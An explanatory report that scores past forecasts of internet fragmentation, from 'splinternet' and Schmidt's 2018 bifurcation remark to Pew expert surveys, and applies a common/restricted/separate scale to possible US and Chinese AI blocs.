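# How Well Past Predictions of Internet Fragmentation Held Up, and What They Teach About Forecasts of AI Blocs

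## What would count as a split, of the internet or of AI?

Internet fragmentation is any change that stops parts of the internet from exchanging traffic, data or services as freely as before. People have predicted it for a quarter of a century. The popular word "splinternet" dates from 2001 and means an internet broken into separate networks, usually along national borders. A later forecast is bifurcation, a split into exactly two systems, one led by the United States and the other by China. *One, Two, or Two Hundred Internets?* (Kohler, 2022) dates this forecast to the start of the trade war between the two countries in 2018. Some people now make a similar forecast about artificial intelligence, that countries will sort themselves into two AI blocs, each sharing suppliers and rules and limiting those of the other.

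Whether any of this has happened depends a good deal on how a split is defined. Kohler reviewed 36 publications on internet fragmentation and found that they used the term for state censorship (the most common use), rival standards bodies, the slow move to a new address format and much else. The internet split long ago if a government blocking a newspaper's website counts, but a split requires far more if the term covers only rival networks that cannot reach each other.

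### How many networks make one internet

The internet is made up of separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. There were about 120,000 of them by Kohler's 2022 figure, run by phone companies, cloud firms, universities, and banks such as the Swiss National Bank. These networks can work as one internet because they share a few things.

The first thing the networks share is a system of addresses. Data travel in small packets, each carrying the numerical addresses of its sender and receiver. The packet format, the Internet Protocol (IP), is the one protocol that every network has to use. To keep the addresses unique, ICANN, a Californian non-profit, gives blocks of them to five regional registries, which pass them on to the networks. The older address format allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which turned out to be too few. The newer one allows more than anyone will need,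 but the two are incompatible, so networks have to run both.

An address is useful only if other networks have a route to it, which they find with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it holds and which others it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on until every network has a table of paths to everywhere else. The procedure takes no account of national borders, but money affects which routes networks choose, since they tend to send traffic over links that cost them nothing. BGP also relies on trust, because a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else.

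People use names rather than numbers, and the domain name system (DNS) translates between them. When someone types a name, a computer called a resolver, usually run by the internet provider, queries a root server to find which machines handle the ending, such as .com or .fr, and then queries those machines to find the site. The DNS root is the single top-level list of endings, and more than a thousand servers around the world hold copies of it.

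The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains why there can be only one public root list. A resolver accepts the first answer it gets and cannot detect that two authorities define the same name differently. With two public roots, two people could click on the same link and arrive at different sites, contrary to what the page's author intended. A company can still use private names on its own network, as long as it gets the public ones from the common root.

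Finally, the networks share technical standards, most of which come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is open to anyone and publishes its standards for free. Websites, apps and platforms run on top of all this. Most people use the internet at this upper level, and most governments regulate it there, for instance through data localization laws, which require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country. A layer is a level that can be judged separately from the others, and a country can cut itself off at one layer while staying fully connected at the next.

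### Technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), published by the World Economic Forum, is the best-known attempt to classify the possibilities, and it divides them by cause. Technical fragmentation covers conditions in the underlying infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging packets or from working the same way at every end point. Governmental fragmentation covers state policies and actions that constrain or prevent people from using the internet to create, distribute or reach information. Commercial fragmentation covers business practices that do the same. Roughly, technical cases are fragmentation "of" the internet, and the other two are mostly fragmentation "on" it, though Drake and his coauthors acknowledge that the boundary blurs.

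In *Internet Fragmentation: An Overview* (2016), William Drake, Vinton Cerf and Wolfgang Kleinwächter collected 28 examples: 12 technical, 10 governmental and 6 commercial. The examples include hotel Wi-Fi login pages that intercept a guest's first click, corporate firewalls (which they consider a good thing), video services that show different films in different countries, censorship, and the possibility of a second DNS root with serious government backing, which they called "the mother of all fragmentations". They also noted that cases differ in how long they last, whether anyone intended them, how deep they go and whether they do harm.

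That breadth suited a paper meant to start a conversation, but it works less well for scoring forecasts, because almost any forecast of fragmentation comes true if hotel Wi-Fi counts. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, made a similar objection in 2017. According to Kohler, he argued that the word should cover only restrictions on connectivity that are intentional, permanent and enforced by a third party. Permanence and third-party enforcement seem right as conditions, but intention is more doubtful. If the old and new address formats drifted apart until the users of one could not reach the users of the other, there would be two internets even though nobody intended it.

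The classification also sorts cases by who caused them, which doesn't show how severe each split is. So the governmental list includes both blocking websites and strategies to build whole "national Internet segments".

### A blocked site and a broken network

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan set out to block YouTube. According to the timeline in *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out addresses in Europe, Pakistan Telecom announced over BGP at 18:47 UTC that it held a block of 256 addresses, including all three that YouTube's name pointed to. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global, forwarded the announcement to the rest of the internet. YouTube was already announcing the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, but routers choose the most specific route available, so they followed the false one. Within two minutes the false route had reached its widest spread, and YouTube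 traffic from around the world was heading for Pakistan.

At 20:07 YouTube's engineers responded by announcing their own route for a block of 256 addresses, which drew back part of the traffic. Eleven minutes later they announced more specific routes for two blocks of 128. PCCW Global withdrew the false route at 21:01. RIPE NCC's data cannot show how many networks lost access to YouTube in the meantime.

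If the announcement had stayed inside Pakistan, it would have been ordinary censorship, with one site blocked for Pakistani users and no effect elsewhere. Once it leaked, people lost YouTube in countries whose governments had no objection to it, because the shared routing system was directing traffic to the wrong place.

Neither the block nor the leak split the internet. The block left a single internet, part of which some users couldn't reach. The leak was a fault, and engineers repaired it with the same protocol that had spread it. The internet would have split only if Pakistan and everyone else had kept using conflicting tables of where those addresses were.

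### Common, restricted, separate

Three levels are enough to describe any layer. A layer is common when everyone uses one shared system, restricted when the system is still shared but some governments or firms block or limit it, and separate when two or more systems cannot work together or are not allowed to.

A layer is restricted if everything would work as soon as the barrier was lifted. It is separate if someone would first have to build a connection or reconcile two conflicting lists. The exception is when two complete systems already run side by side and only a law keeps them apart. They also count as separate, because each can run without the other.

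A split counts as permanent here if a layer stays separate for at least ten years, since nobody can observe forever. This rules out episodes like the one in January 1998, when Jon Postel, who had long looked after the internet's names and numbers, got the operators of eight root servers to follow a master copy at his own university instead of the official one. In Kohler's account, the root was briefly split. Bill Clinton's internet adviser then telephoned Postel and threatened him with legal liability.

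The ten-year threshold is a convention, and it can make a temporary split look permanent. Rival families of network protocols competed from the 1970s to the 1990s, and an observer in 1988 might reasonably have called that layer permanently separate, but IP won a few years later. A layer that separated in 2020 also cannot pass the test before 2030, so a forecast about AI may look right for years before anyone can confirm it.

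Two kinds of country are hard to classify using these levels. The first filters foreign websites heavily but uses the same DNS root as everyone else. China, with its Great Firewall, is the obvious example. Such a country still shares addresses and names with the rest of the world, but its platform layer is at least restricted. That layer may even be separate where domestic services have replaced the blocked ones, which has to be judged platform by platform. The second kind has its own national root. When Kohler was writing, Russia was the only country that had unilaterally created one. If a national root returned the same answers as the global one, names would still be common in practice. The naming layer would begin to separate when the same name led two people to different places.

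North Korea is the second kind of country, where the public has only ever had a domestic network. According to Williams (2026), in *Beyond Pyongyang*, phones there cannot call abroad, and their data service reaches only an internal network, not the internet. That applies to some six to seven million mobile lines. *Internet Freedom in the DPRK*, by the campaign group PSCORE, reports that public access to the internet has been banned from the beginning, with exceptions for officials, some researchers and workers abroad.

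Yet the North Korean state is on the ordinary internet. It received the ending .kp in 2007, according to ICANN's *Redelegation of the .KP domain representing the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2011), and IANA's *Delegation Record for .KP* lists a Pyongyang company as its manager. Victims of terror attacks who held unpaid American judgments asked US courts for control of the North Korean, Iranian and Syrian endings, and Kohler notes that the courts refused twice, with the US government's support. Foreigners can normally read the state's news sites. Nearly all of these sites went offline for more than a day in October 2026, as Reddy (2026) reported in *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline in mysterious outage*, but an outage does not move a country from one level to another.

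So North Korea's state counts as part of the common internet, while its public counts as separate and has for well over ten years. That is still weak evidence for forecasts that the internet would break up, because fragmentation is a change, and the North Korean public never had the connection that a split would have taken away.

### The same levels for AI

AI also has layers, and the same levels apply with one change. No technical rule requires two countries' AI systems to exchange anything, so for AI "common" means that buyers in most countries can get the same products.

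| Layer | What it is | Restricted | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | A government limits sales to some countries | Each side makes its own, and neither can buy the other's |
| Cloud | Computing power for rent in data centres | Providers turn away some customers, or states bar foreign providers from sensitive work | Customers can rent only from their own side |
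| Models | The trained systems themselves | A developer or state blocks use in certain places | Each side uses only its own models |
| Applications | Products built on models, such as assistants and office software | Some countries ban some products | Products from one side do not work, or are illegal, on the other |
| Rules | Laws, safety tests and technical standards | Countries accept each other's tests only in part | Obeying one rulebook means breaking the other |

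Open-weight models make the models row harder to fill in than it looks. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so a government can forbid their use but has trouble keeping copies out.

The members of an AI bloc must share suppliers and rules and also limit those of a rival group. A country that buys American chips and runs Chinese models belongs to neither side. Joining a club such as WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China proposed, or the US-led Pax Silica does not by itself make a bloc.

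### Three terms for judging a forecast

A resolution criterion is the observable fact that settles whether a forecast came true. "The internet will fracture by 2020" lacks one. A forecast that includes one is "By 2020 at least one government will make its internet providers use a root that sends existing .com names to different sites", which people who otherwise disagree could check.

A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. If forecasters had predicted a permanent split of some shared technology fifty times and been right five times, the base rate would be 10 percent, and that would be the starting estimate of the chance that the next such prediction is right.

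A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable when working out a base rate. For a split in AI, it might be earlier forecasts about the internet, rival technical standards, or Cold War export controls, and each would probably give a different rate. The choice is a judgement, and a forecaster who makes it after seeing the rates can get almost any answer.

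## Who predicted that the internet would split, and what did they say?

Estimating a base rate requires a list of past forecasts, which is hard to compile for the internet. Many people have warned that the network might break apart, but hardly any gave a date, and none of those below gave a probability. Some were describing a change they thought had already begun. Scoring a forecast requires knowing what its author expected, at which layer of the internet, why, by when and with how much confidence. Other people's summaries tend to drop the deadline and the hedges, so a forecast gets a number here only if its author's own words are available.

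### The word "splinternet" started as a proposal

The word "splinternet" comes from Clyde Wayne Crews, then a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, who used it in *Forbes* in 2001. He favoured a split because the internet was collecting rules on privacy, copyright, domain names and much else, which he blamed on the fact that nobody owned it. If it were to "splinter and go private", each network could have an owner who set the ground rules by contract. Banks and hospitals could keep confidential records on their own network, parents could choose one without pornography, and people who disliked advertisers tracking their clicks could pay for one that banned tracking.

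Crews wanted borders between owners, not countries. He made a few predictions in passing, such as that parallel internets could be physically running "in short order". He thought the main obstacle was getting enough people to join, which he called "a horrendous marketing and money problem". Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Do You Want a New Internet?* records that Adam Thierer later revived the idea, again as an alternative to regulation. Crews gave the debate its word, but he has no numbered entry in the register because he was recommending a split.

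The older word, "balkanization", is just as ambiguous. According to Kohler, two economists wrote in 1996 of "cyberbalkans", meaning people retreating into online groups that shared their interests, and other writers of the late 1990s used "balkanization" for pricing disputes between internet providers. The word came to mean division along national lines in the mid-2000s. In 2004 the law professor Tim Wu described national networks that the Internet Protocol still linked but that were "for many purposes separate". Counting old warnings by searching for the word will therefore mix several different forecasts.

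### Rival roots and walled gardens, 2005–2010

At the 2003 and 2005 sessions of a United Nations summit on the information society, China, Russia and other governments wanted states to run the internet through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Western governments and companies defended ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force. In 2006 *Newsweek* ran an article headlined "The Internet Splits Up". Kohler's summary lists dangers including rival DNS roots, censorship, French and German funding for a European search engine, and demands for domain names in non-Latin scripts. The summary gives no deadline or degree of confidence, so this warning is not in the register.

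In the first numbered forecast, The Economist's briefing *A virtual counter-revolution* (2010) said that the internet "appears to be balkanising" under three pressures. Governments were reasserting themselves. India, for example, threatened to cut off BlackBerry phones unless its authorities could access the messages. Large technology firms such as Facebook and Apple were building territories where they made the rules. Network owners wanted to run faster and slower lanes for different kinds of traffic.

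The Economist thought it too early to speak of separate "internets" but saw a danger that the network would splinter along geographical and commercial lines. It also said some people feared that China might one day start its own domain name system (DNS) to control what its citizens could see. It added that the trend might reverse if governments came to value a freer internet or users left Facebook for something more open.

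The Economist quoted two academics with different views of the worst case. Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota did not expect the islands to separate physically, because universal connectivity was too valuable. He thought the question was how high the walls between them would be. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School compared the internet to world trade, which can collapse when protectionism goes too far. He argued that a network can dissolve as fast as it grew, but thought this "rather unlikely today".

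*Brace Yourself for the Segmented Internet* had taken a position close to Odlyzko's. It predicted that governments would run their countries' connections rather like a company's internal network, with local rules and guarded gateways, but would never cut off the outside world, because they needed it for trade and research. The essay is undated, so it cannot go on a dated register.

### After Snowden, 2013–2017

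In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's internet traffic the agency was monitoring. Brazil's president called for a direct undersea cable to Europe, and Germany looked into a German-only network (Bego 2017, *The end of the web*). According to Kohler, this is when "fragmentation" became truly popular as a topic. Writers in *Slate* and at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, urged governments to prevent it, and the leaders of several technical bodies jointly warned of fragmentation at the national level.

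The firmest prediction of that year came from Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab. He wrote in *The Guardian* that "Internet fragmentation will bring about a paradoxical de-globalization of the world". Kohler reads this as a forecast that governments would create several national internets by restricting access and connections. In that sentence, Kaspersky assumes fragmentation will happen and predicts its consequence without giving a date.

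Four years later Nesta, a British innovation foundation, put the splinternet among its ten predictions for 2017. Katja Bego wrote the entry and then a longer version, in which she expected governments to abandon the open internet and build independent networks. She thought they would do so because they feared cyber-attacks like the one that had knocked out much of the internet on the American east coast in October 2016, could not contain false news, and distrusted the American firms and institutions they relied on. That distrust, she wrote, would lead them to "aggressively start to pursue" domestic alternatives to the big American platforms.

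Bego defined a split more strictly than most. She thought no country was yet a real internet island, not even China, because it had not built separate infrastructure. She named China, Russia, Europe and "even Trump's America" as candidates to leave first, and thought Brazil or Turkey might see reason to follow. Part of this appealed to her, because she wanted the European Union to build its own decentralised network and run it as a public good.

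It is unclear how confident she was. She writes in the article's introduction that countries are "going to break away", but in the body that the end of the worldwide internet "might be" near. The only deadline is in the title of the Nesta series, and the article doesn't make clear whether she expected countries to leave during 2017 or only to start preparing. Her two claims are about different layers, networks and platforms, so the register counts them separately.

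### Eric Schmidt's two internets, 2018

The most quoted forecast came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, in September 2018, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him at a private event in San Francisco organised by the investment firm Village Global. The exact words are in Conversations with Tyler's *Eric Schmidt on the Life-Changing Magic of Systematizing, Scaling, and Saying "Thanks"* (2018). Cowen asked how likely the internet was to fragment over the next 20 years, and mentioned China's Great Firewall and the European Union's separate course on regulation. He then asked how likely it was that there would be three or four separate internets in 10 or 15 years.

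Schmidt replied that the "most likely scenario now is not splintering but rather a bifurcation", with China leading one internet and America presumably leading the other. Cowen had asked twice for a probability and offered three time horizons, but Schmidt gave neither a number nor a date.

His reasoning started from China's commercial success. He had just been there, and the size of the companies and the wealth they had created impressed him. He expected China to lead the world in some products and services and to sell them abroad, and he saw "a real danger" that censorship and government controls would spread with them. He also thought it "perfectly possible" that the countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, which he put at about 60, would adopt China's infrastructure too, with some loss of freedom. "Perfectly possible" is a weaker claim than "most likely", and a split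 that reached well beyond China's borders would depend on those countries adopting that infrastructure.

Schmidt predicted a split in products, services and the infrastructure under them, and he expected China's exports to cause it. His answer did not mention the DNS root, addresses or routing. It also left out American sanctions, although Kohler found that by 2022 writers on bifurcation discussed them as often as anything China did.

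The press supplied the date of 2028. Lora Kolodny's CNBC report on the event was headlined *Former Google CEO predicts the internet will split in two by 2028*, and CircleID's *Internet Will Split Into Chinese-Led and US-Led Versions Within the Next Decade* repeated her date. The Next Web's *Ex-Google CEO* (2018) instead gave 10 to 15 years, as did Kevin Allison of the news site GZERO Media, who quoted Cowen's second question. Schmidt was answering that question, so the fairest horizon is 2028 to 2033, though judging him by the first question would extend it to 2038. All of these dates are still ahead.

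It is also unclear what would have to happen by then for the prediction to come true. Allison offered three readings at the time. On a geographical reading, the split had in many ways already happened, because some 800 million Chinese users were behind the Great Firewall, so Schmidt would have been describing the present. On a political reading, the world would divide over how to run the internet, with companies and consumers deciding in one part and the state in the other. On a technological reading, there would be two spheres with different standards, and other countries would have to decide which to adopt. Only the technological reading makes this a demanding forecast. "Most likely" is ambiguous too, since it might mean more likely than not or only more likely than splintering into several pieces.

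Kohler found one earlier discussion of a two-way split, from 2016, but credits Schmidt's remark and the American sanctions on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei with starting the conversation. In 2019, a year after Schmidt spoke, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned the General Assembly of "the possibility of a Great Fracture", in which the two largest economies would each have their own currency, trade rules, military strategy, internet and AI capacities. In 2020 the legal scholar Kimberley Houser listed separate pools of AI training data among the ways the two sides might divide.

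### Russia, New IP and the war, 2019–2026

Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 required the country's internet providers to use a national DNS. Daniel Voelsen of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs soon listed it among the threats to the internet in *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation*. Kohler wrote that if other countries followed Russia, they might coordinate their DNS roots through the ITU or a similar body, which could split global standards. He presented this as a possibility and did not forecast it.

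The other warning was about New IP, a redesign of the Internet Protocol that Huawei took to the ITU. In *Standardising the Splinternet* (2020), Stacie Hoffmann, Dominique Lazanski and Emily Taylor treated it as part of a Chinese campaign there, along with a blockchain-based naming system and another alternative to the DNS. According to Kohler's summary, they feared a divided root and two camps, a Western one using the Task Force's standards and an "Eastern" one using the ITU's. As with *Newsweek*, only the summary is available here, so neither this warning nor Voelsen's has a number.

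In *The Splinternet* (2021), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued that the internet "is being balkanized" and that the process was "already far along". He saw a return to walled gardens, some run by companies and the rest increasingly defined by national borders. According to Kohler's outline, the article covers topics ranging from European privacy law and bans on Chinese apps to sanctions on Huawei, incompatible 5G standards and a divided DNS.

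Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made Western sanctions a possible cause of a split. Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains from the DNS root. ICANN refused, and its chief executive warned that cutting off access as a punishment would permanently damage trust in the system. Forty-one digital rights groups, led by Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation, warned that a splinternet might hurt antiwar Russians' attempts to organise and report. *Preparing for the splinternet*, a mailing-list post from that March, quotes their warning. Both warnings depended on governments or ICANN taking a certain step, so neither can be proved wrong unless someone takes it.

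The Council on Foreign Relations task force published *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace: Foreign Policy for a Fragmented Internet* in the same year. The subtitle presents fragmentation as a fact. The evidence Kohler lists includes data localization, Russia's national DNS, censorship and internet shutdowns, which belong to several layers of the internet.

Andrew Sullivan, then head of the non-profit Internet Society, was more guarded. Sullivan (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that people might see different versions of the same information depending on what a government or company approved, and that some firms would withdraw from countries to avoid costs or legal trouble. People might still call the result the internet, but it would "no longer be the real thing". He defined the real internet as open, decentralised and accessible to all, so by his standard it could end even if all networks stayed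 connected.

In June 2026, Hawkins (2026) wrote in *The internet is breaking up* that "the global internet is fragmenting" because states had deliberately chosen to build and control their own infrastructure. He blamed the Snowden revelations, digital sanctions, the example of China's self-contained system and dependence on foreign platforms during the pandemic. He described a split into more than two parts, with China building inward, Russia fortifying, India staying non-aligned and the United States treating technology as a security matter. Hawkins claimed that the split was under way, but not that it was complete. He still considered a world in which data and services stop crossing borders a risk, and he wanted European rules on interoperability to help prevent it.

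### Milton Mueller's case against a split

Mueller argued in *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) that most of these people were worrying about the wrong thing. He considers the benefits of worldwide communication overwhelming, according to a review by Budnitsky (2017). A real break-up would therefore have large economic costs. Among other things, it would make online transactions more expensive and global brands harder to maintain, according to Kohler's account of the book.

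A network becomes more valuable to each member as more people join, which economists call a network effect. A country that adopted an incompatible protocol, or its own DNS root that conflicted with the common one, would lose contact with nearly everyone, while everyone else would lose contact only with that country. Rival roots and redesigned protocols therefore never gather enough users to threaten IP and the DNS. Mueller writes that network effects "have consistently defeated, and will continue to defeat" any general loss of technical compatibility, and he attaches no deadline or hedge to that forecast.

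Mueller thinks "fragmentation" is the wrong word for filtering, even though censorship looks like an obvious example of it. He argues that governments often block things with the same techniques that legitimate local actors use to protect their own networks and users, and that digital technology is flexible enough to allow both.

Mueller argues that governments really want alignment, meaning that flows of information should match national borders so that each state can control its own. The Internet Governance Project's *Video of the month* (2017), a summary from his research group, identifies this as the real threat. He thinks that talk of fragmentation obscures it, partly because people are confused and partly because some use such talk to disguise their aims. After the Snowden leaks, for example, people who wanted to keep the existing governance bodies could defend them against governments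 by presenting national control as a threat to the internet itself.

Mueller's remedy is "popular sovereignty in cyberspace". Hill, in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, recommends Mueller's book but calls it a "tract" and its preferred form of governance utopian. But a reader can reject popular sovereignty and still accept Mueller's forecast that network effects will hold the protocols together.

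A country could also keep IP and the common root but replace every foreign platform with a domestic one without proving his forecast wrong. Schmidt's forecast, read loosely, might not be proven wrong either.

### Kohler's three futures

Kohler describes three possible futures, with one global internet, two internets led by the United States and China, or many national ones. He does not estimate how likely each is. His main contribution is showing that a split in two and a split into national internets have different causes, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

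China supports national control of the internet and encourages other governments to want it, since that reduces their dependence on the United States. The United States has usually opposed digital borders because its companies gained most from a network without them, but a split in two changes that calculation. Kohler finds that this limits Mueller's argument, because network effects discourage a newcomer from leaving, but the largest network may gain by shutting a rival out. Early in the twentieth century, for example, Britain's Marconi Company, which led in ship radio, refused to exchange messages with equipment from its German competitor Telefunken, falsely blaming technical incompatibility.

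In Kohler's view, the United States now does something similar to key Chinese firms by law, through sanctions on parts of the technology that they cannot easily replace. This also gives China a reason to build its own. He concludes that bifurcation comes mainly from a political wish to connect less, and much less from technical incompatibility. Only the United States and China can compete at every layer, and they may be able to make many other countries choose between them. If they did, Kohler expects the Chinese side would be more fragmented, because China promotes national control.

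He largely agrees with Mueller about the protocols themselves. He calls fears that anyone would deliberately design a new architecture to be incompatible with IP "unfounded". He thought New IP was unlikely to spread beyond specific uses in the foreseeable future, and that replacing IP altogether would take decades and need the Chinese government's backing. He does expect pressure for more national control and censorship, which he describes as a return to normal, since states largely controlled telecommunications from about 1840 to 1990.

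### The forecasts to be scored

Forecasts 5 and 9 are that the internet would not split, so a layer that stays common counts in their favour. Words in quotation marks are the authors' own. Where the last column has no quoted words, the author simply asserted the claim.

| No. | Who and when | What they expected | Layer | Expected cause | Deadline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Economist, 2010 | The internet splinters along geographical and commercial lines | Platforms, perhaps names | Governments, technology firms, network owners | None | "a danger" |
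| 2 | Kaspersky, 2013 | National internets de-globalize the world | Not specified | Government restrictions | None | "will" |
| 3 | Bego, 2017 | Countries leave and build independent networks | Routing and infrastructure | Cyber-attacks, false news, distrust | 2017, from the series title | "might" to "going to" |
| 4 | Bego, 2017 | Governments pursue domestic alternatives to American platforms | Platforms | Distrust of American firms | 2017, from the series title | "will" |
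| 5 | *Will the Internet Fragment?*, 2017 | Global technical compatibility survives | Routing, names, standards | Network effects | None | "will continue" |
| 6 | Schmidt, 2018 | One Chinese-led internet and one presumably led by America | Platforms and infrastructure | China's commercial success and exports | 2028 to 2033, from the question | "most likely" |
| 7 | Guterres, 2019 | Two separate worlds, each with its own internet and AI | All | Rivalry between the two largest economies | None | "possibility" |
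| 8 | *The Splinternet*, 2021 | Walled gardens, increasingly national, replace the shared internet | All, mainly platforms | National laws and private companies | Already under way | Asserted |
| 9 | Kohler, 2022 | New IP stays within specific uses, and new protocols remain compatible with IP | Standards | Network effects and market forces | "foreseeable future" for New IP | "unlikely" to spread |
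| 10 | Sullivan, 2023 | Content and services differ by country until the open internet is gone | Platforms | Government and company controls, legal risk | None | "might" |
| 11 | Hawkins, 2026 | States divide the internet by building and controlling their own infrastructure | Infrastructure, names, platforms | Deliberate state choices | Already under way | Asserted |

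## Did experts expect a split or a world without borders?

Most people in the register spoke up because they saw some kind of split coming, so their forecasts can't show what experts in general expected. Other evidence comes from two famous predictions that governments would fail to put borders on the internet, and from a series of surveys in which hundreds of specialists answered the same questions about a fixed year.

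### Barlow and Clinton on borders

In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, John Perry Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world that they "have no sovereignty where we gather". Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He was angry about a new American law that, in his account, made it illegal to swear online.

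Most of his text makes claims about what governments have a right to do, which no later event could prove wrong, but it contains one prediction. He wrote that China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace". He thought these might work for a short time, but not "in a world that will soon be blanketed in bit-bearing media", where people could copy anything and send it anywhere at no cost.

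Barlow accepted in the declaration that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. This weakens his argument, because a state that can arrest a writer or fine a company with a local office doesn't have to stop every copy of what they publish. By 2004 his comment on the declaration's optimism was "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

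Clinton (2000) made the other well-known prediction in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, while urging Congress to give China permanent normal trade relations. He said China's attempt to crack down on the internet was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall." As evidence, he cited the rise in China's internet addresses from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He expected the number to pass 20 million within the next year, and said equipment would get cheaper once China dropped its tariffs.

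Clinton said that joining the World Trade Organization would not make China free overnight or guarantee reform, but he did not qualify his prediction about censorship or give it a date. His argument assumes that a government loses control as more of its people get connected. Internet use grew as he expected, but in 2018 China's roughly 800 million internet users were behind the Great Firewall.

### How Pew and Elon asked the experts

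From 2004, the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina regularly asked specialists about the future of the internet. They called these exercises canvassings because the respondents were not a representative sample.

*The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) surveyed 742 people between November 2005 and April 2006. A few years earlier, Anderson and Rainie had asked about 200 people who had written about the internet in the early 1990s to bring in others, which produced 304 participants. They invited those 304 again, asked them to invite colleagues, and also wrote to active members of bodies such as ICANN and the Internet Society. More than half of the 742 respondents had been online before 1993, and only about a quarter lived outside North America.

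Later rounds were larger but no more representative. Anderson and Rainie's *The Future of the Internet* (2010) draws on 895 answers, 371 of them from longtime experts and the rest from people recruited by other experts or the project's own contacts. The 2011 round, covered in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility*, had 1,021 answers, and the round behind Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014) had more than 1,400. Five of the questions relate to fragmentation. Some rows in the table don't add up to 100% because of rounding or because some people gave no answer.

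| Round | Answers | Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed or chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 742 | By 2020 the world's networks work together perfectly, and anyone can get cheap mobile access | 56% | 43% |
| 2005–06 | 742 | By 2020 the free flow of information completely blurs national boundaries | 52% | 44% |
| 2009–10 | 895 | Until 2020 the internet mostly keeps the end-to-end principle, with few restrictions on information | 61% | 33% |
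| 2011 | 1,021 | In 2020 the world expects Western technology firms to follow norms such as protecting citizens from their governments | 51% | 39% |
| 2014 | Over 1,400 | By 2025 there are significant changes for the worse in how people get and share content online | 35% | 65% |

Based on these numbers, most respondents expected the internet to stay open, and in 2006 a small majority even expected borders to fade. Their written comments were much gloomier than their answers.

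### What the majorities meant

Most of those who agreed in 2006 that networks would work together had reservations, which Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* quotes at length. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, expected a cheap global network by 2020 but thought various interests would still be working to limit how well its parts connected. Ross Rader of the internet company Tucows disagreed, predicting that by 2020 network providers would have "succeeded in Balkanizing the existing global network" into walled gardens for profit. His forecast is unusual in having a date and no hedge. Individual answers like his have no number in the register, because picking a few out of hundreds would be arbitrary.

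An "agree" vote on the question about borders did not always mean that the expert expected borders to be replaced. The full statement said that city-states, corporate groupings and other networked organisations would replace national boundaries. David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's original architects, rejected that main claim but still voted for the statement, writing, "I agree, except that I don't think national boundaries will be replaced." Others who shared his view voted against the statement because of the word "completely". The technology writer Fred Hapgood also voted against it, but he thought it would all come true nearer to 2120.

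Some respondents disagreed with the idea itself. Joe Bishop, an executive at the software firm Marratech, pointed out that states can control access to the internet if they choose. The sociologist Barry Wellman wrote, "We still have bodies", which comes close to identifying the weak point in Barlow's declaration.

Pew Research Center set these comments beside a book of the time, *Who Controls the Internet?* by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu. They argued that a bordered internet was already forming and that much of the demand for it came from ordinary people. Citizens want their government to block harm from abroad, companies want predictable law, and tastes differ from place to place. Governments can also easily pressure companies by threatening to shut them out of their market. If Goldsmith and Wu were right, Barlow had misjudged both what users wanted and what states could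 do.

The 2010 question was about the end-to-end principle, the idea that the network should only carry packets and leave everything else to the computers at either end. Those computers check that a file arrived intact, encrypt it if necessary and run the application. This lets anyone launch a new service without asking network operators to change anything. The rival statement was that institutions in the middle would win the right to manage information and how people reach it. In this report's terms, even that would make the internet restricted but nowhere near separate.

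Clark thought the choice was a poor one. He wrote that many users find it a pain to install and maintain complicated software and are better off with professionally run services, and that what mattered was whether they could still choose providers they trusted. Karl Auerbach, a network engineer, expected a "lumpy" internet as companies locked in customers, countries built firewalls and the older addresses ran out. Michael Dillon, a consultant for BT, thought private networks would protect the public internet, because anyone who wanted a more controlled network could use one instead of pressing the public internet to change. In Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV*, Rich Osborne of the University of Exeter expected more regional control and separate "sub-webs" in different languages, with most content still freely available.

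In 2011 the question was about companies. The winning statement was that the world would *expect* Western firms to follow norms, and that a firm that blocked protesters' internet use for an authoritarian government would face significant penalties in other markets. People often shorten this to "technology firms will protect users from governments", which is a stronger claim. A significant number of those who chose the statement added that they really expected the opposite, that firms would make money from filtering for such governments. Pew Research Center doesn't say how many. If they made up seven of the 51 points, the pessimists were ahead by 46 to 44.

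By 2014 Edward Snowden had exposed the NSA's surveillance, and the first threat respondents named was that states would block, filter, segment and balkanize the internet. The researcher danah boyd predicted that data sharing would get "geographically fragmented in challenging ways". James Hendler, a computer scientist who helped design the web, expected repressive governments to work hard at stopping information but thought integration would win over time. Yet 65% of respondents answered that there would be no significant change for the worse, though some of them said this was their hope and not necessarily their prediction.

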